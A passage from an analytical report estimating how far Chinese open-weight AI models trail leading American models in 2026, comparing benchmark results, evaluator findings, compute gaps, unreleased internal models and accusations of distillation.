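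The result is sensitive to small changes in the score. If V4-Pro had scored 38%, the earliest model in DeepSeek's two papers to match it would have been Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the lag would have been less than three months. Leading models improve in jumps, so a follower that scores slightly higher may appear months closer.

The measured lag depends even more on the choice of test. On DeepSeek's Codeforces test, V4-Pro was rated 3206 and GPT-5.4 3168, so V4-Pro did not lag. Analysts therefore usually combine many tests into one index before they look for a matching date.

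The lag also depends on when someone measures it. A model that is three months behind at release will be six months behind three months later if its developer has released nothing better. Estimates made just after a Chinese release therefore tend to be shorter than the average over a year.

### What outside testers found

On 1 May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), published an evaluation of V4-Pro. According to Digital Today, CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five areas and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the lag is about eight months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that V4-Pro was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed.

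DeepSeek thought it had reached GPT-5's level much earlier than CAISI found. In December 2025, four months after GPT-5's release, it wrote that V3.2 was comparable to GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because DeepSeek compared only reasoning, while CAISI combined several kinds of ability. DeepSeek wants customers, so it has reason to report a small gap. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and could cite a large gap as evidence that they work.

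The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, in the institute's tests of hacking and other cybersecurity skills, V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The two organisations tested different sets of models, so the later figure does not show that the lag had grown again.

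The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the shortest recent estimate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, he used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with this. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released on 24 October, scored 51.1% without tools, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot's table for K3 shows that Fable 5 had scored 53.3% by mid-July. K3.1 Pro was therefore at least three months behind on that test.

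Dborin had extrapolated Artificial Analysis's scores to predict that an open model would match the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. Raschka found the three-month lag on that date. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index by then, but the prediction was still wrong by Raschka's measure.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared open and closed models in a report covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The best closed models could handle tasks of eight to 12 hours, and Mozilla estimated that open models reached the same level 4.4 months later.

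Mozilla also calculated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. But the rates come from a few models, and Mozilla campaigns for open AI.

At the other extreme, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) tested models by having them play the board game Risk against each other under time limits. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 10 to 13 months older. The result is weak evidence of general ability, because OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also beat newer OpenAI models. Playing quickly seems to have mattered a lot.

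In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged from benchmarks and early users' reports that K3 was at least four months behind, and probably about six.

| Source | Date | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | April 2026 model | V4-Pro, reasoning | 3–6 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* | May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, playing Risk | at least 10–13 |
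| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3, overall judgement | at least 4, probably 6 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | open models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | open models, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis scores | 3 |

Older estimates do not show a steady trend. SemiAnalysis considers DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, the model that caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, open models trailed by an average of three months in an October 2025 estimate and four months in early 2026. By mid-2026, many Western analysts still thought Chinese models were at least six months behind, but they were less sure after seeing GLM-5.2's scores, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's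 largest open AI model*.

### Why the estimates differ

Harder tests show a larger gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model carries out jobs by typing commands into a computer, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 90.6% and Opus 5 scored 89.1%. On the newer, harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%.

A Chinese developer can sometimes close such a gap quickly. Kimi K3 scored 12.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in DeepSeek's September table. In ITHome's table two months later, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, mainly through more reinforcement learning. Differences in how the two companies ran the test may explain part of the increase.

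Other scores improved much less. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro scored 39.4% and GPT-6 Astra 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, they scored 38.1% and 68.1%. A few months of further training can evidently teach a model to use a computer well, but matching the specialist knowledge of the best American models seems to take longer.

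The way testers award points can also hide a gap. ProgramBench asks models to write whole programs and checks them with many small tests. In Moonshot's table, K3 scores 77.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 77.6. DeepSeek's table counts only attempts that earn at least 95% of the points, and K3 scores 17.5% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 23%. K3 seems to get most of a program right about as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gets nearly all of it right less often.

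Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months when the test data are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. Nobody can train on questions they have not seen, so this is good evidence that public scores overstate open models' abilities. American developers can tune to public tests too, but the wider gap on private tests suggests that they do it less or benefit less from it. Some of the difference may exist because the private tests cover harder subjects.

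The same analysis shows how much the estimated lag depends on researchers' choice of cut-off scores. In the comments, a reader calculated V4-Pro's lag on one test, and the author agreed with the method. Depending on the cut-off, V4-Pro was five months behind models from November 2025, or eight to nine months behind Grok 4 and GPT-5 Pro.

Small leads on public tests can depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% on the programming test DeepSWE with the harness that the test's official rules require, ahead of Opus 5's 74.0%. With seven other set-ups, its score ranged from 65.5% to 72.6%. The 0.2-point lead is therefore no evidence that V4.1-Flash is better at programming.

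Developers usually publish scores at the highest reasoning effort, which can hide how many tokens those scores took. At a quarter of the maximum setting, V4.1-Flash scored 66% on DeepSWE. The maximum setting added about eight points but used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Mowshowitz thinks K3 typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. If every model had the same token budget, Chinese models would probably trail by more.

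Data from real users avoid some of these problems. The testing site Agent Arena tracks people's ordinary work with AI agents and counts signs of success or failure, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only 13th overall. That position fits Moonshot's July remark about user experience better than the near-parity on many benchmarks does. The ranking is hard to convert into a lag in months because one American company may have several models above K3.1 Pro.

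### Why the lag in compute is longer

A company can be a few months behind in models and still lack the chips it needs for the next one. Lag in compute can be expressed in time too, if the leader's supply grows at a steady rate:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(leader's yearly growth)

At the end of 2025, American compute was about 11 times China's, or about five times counting smuggled and rented chips. If American compute triples every year, as the world's stock did in 2025, China's compute lags by 2.2 years, or 1.5 years counting those chips. The same calculation puts DeepSeek more than three years behind OpenAI, if the leaked transcript was right that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 H-series chips in May 2026.

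Model releases lag much less because developers learn to do more with each chip. Moonshot says changes in design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, which was a year older. Followers can also skip many experiments that have already failed for others.

DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash did better than its V4-Pro on nearly all the programming and agent tests in the company's September table, with less than half the pre-training compute. The usual rule for estimating that compute is six operations per active parameter per token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives at most about 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

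However, V4-Pro did better on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with 42.7% against 39.1%, and on a test of graduate-level science. This supports DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 that a model trained with less compute knows less. Better methods let DeepSeek build a more useful agent with fewer operations, but they did not fully make up for having a smaller model on questions that require specialist knowledge.

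Moonshot took the opposite approach with K3, making it very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Mowshowitz attributes many of K3's gains to its size and expects Moonshot to need a while before it can make another such increase. K3.1 Pro has the same total size and uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. That is twice as many as V4-Pro uses, but far fewer than the 800 billion that Liang Wenfeng believed the largest foreign models used. The lag in releases could grow towards the lag in compute if the next big improvement requires a much larger model, but Chinese companies may stay only a few months behind if it comes from better training of existing models.

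### Do unreleased American models hide part of the gap?

Tang Jie argued in January that rankings of open models made China look too good because they left out closed American models. Tests by CAISI, AISI and Raschka also include closed models that companies sell to the public, and in those tests Chinese models trailed by three to eight months in 2026.

Raschka's estimate excludes models that American companies use internally but have not released, and outsiders usually cannot test them. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by one such model, containing solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. The manuscripts show that OpenAI had a very strong mathematical system before the public could use it, but not how many months ahead of Chinese models it was, because there are no results for Chinese models on the same problems.

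Chinese companies use their models before release too. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels late in K3's own development. A comparison of the best models inside each country's laboratories therefore has to allow for both delays:

internal lag = lag between releases + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches an American one released four months earlier. If the American company had used its model internally for five months before release and the Chinese company for one, the lag between their laboratories would be eight months. If both had used their models internally for two months, the lag would be four. Companies rarely say when a model first became useful internally, so outsiders can't calculate the actual lag.

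American companies may now be waiting longer to release their models. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If American companies hold back better models while Chinese companies keep releasing theirs, the gap on public tests will shrink even if the laboratories' internal models are as far apart as before.

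Tang was therefore right that secrecy hides part of the gap, and this may matter more at the end of 2026 than it did in January. There is less evidence for his suggestion that the gap might be widening. Between October 2025 and early 2026, the lag on Epoch AI's index grew by a month, but AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk. The hidden part of the gap could have grown, but no public measurement can confirm or rule this out.

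### Distillation and what would happen without it

American companies say Chinese developers have kept the gap small partly by copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold millions of conversations with Claude, in violation of its terms of service, and of training models on the results. It made similar accusations against DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, according to Miraflow.

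Training on a stronger model's answers can be much cheaper than paying experts to write examples. Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not afford to pay experts on the scale that American companies do.

Moonshot denies that K3 owed its performance to distillation. Anthropic can see how customers use its accounts, so it is well placed to detect suspicious patterns, but it also competes with Moonshot and benefits if customers think K3 is a copy. Outsiders can't check either company's claims without seeing the training data. People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that American supporters of open models increasingly regard it as a legitimate technique.

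The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven abilities may be evidence of distillation. K3 came close to American models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics. A developer that copied the American models' answers to common requests might well get this result, especially if those models refused to give detailed help with hacking. But training mainly for popular tests or using less compute could also produce it without any copying. The pattern also varies among Chinese companies. V4.1-Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 88.1% to 84.5% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, but scored less than half as much as Sol on ExploitGym, which requires working attacks.

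DeepSeek's papers openly describe distillation, but mostly from the company's own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all. V4.1-Flash learned from more than 40 such teachers. Each training step compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with the teacher's. DeepSeek calculates the teacher's probabilities from numbers inside the model, which customers of Claude or GPT do not receive, so the method requires teachers that DeepSeek can run on its own computers.

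That does not rule out using American models' answers at another stage. DeepSeek seems aware of the suspicion, since it labels one table in the V4 paper "external models included strictly for evaluation purposes".

The V3.2 paper contains better evidence that a developer can improve a model without a stronger teacher. DeepSeek used its own model to invent practice tasks for agents. The model solved only 12% of a sample on the first try, while the best closed model tested solved 62%. Reinforcement learning on such tasks substantially improved V3.2's results on three outside benchmarks. The model could learn from tasks it usually failed, without a better model's demonstrations, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

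Copying alone also cannot explain why a model would outperform the ones it copied. K3.1 Pro scored 73.3% on Automation Bench-AA, a test of office work, while the best of the three American models in the same table, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 69.5%. It seems fair to conclude, as Mowshowitz does, that distillation was clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it.

If American companies could block all distillation, it would probably affect post-training most. Mowshowitz thought K3 was closer to the American models in post-training than in pre-training. Without American models' answers to learn from, Moonshot might fall further behind in post-training, and its overall lag might grow from about six months towards the longer lag in pre-training.

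Early evidence, from Zhipu's late GLM-5.5, suggests a delay of months rather than years. Developers can pay more experts, create more tasks that computers can check, or learn from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. These alternatives need money, time and chips, so a complete block would hurt small companies more than Alibaba or Tencent.
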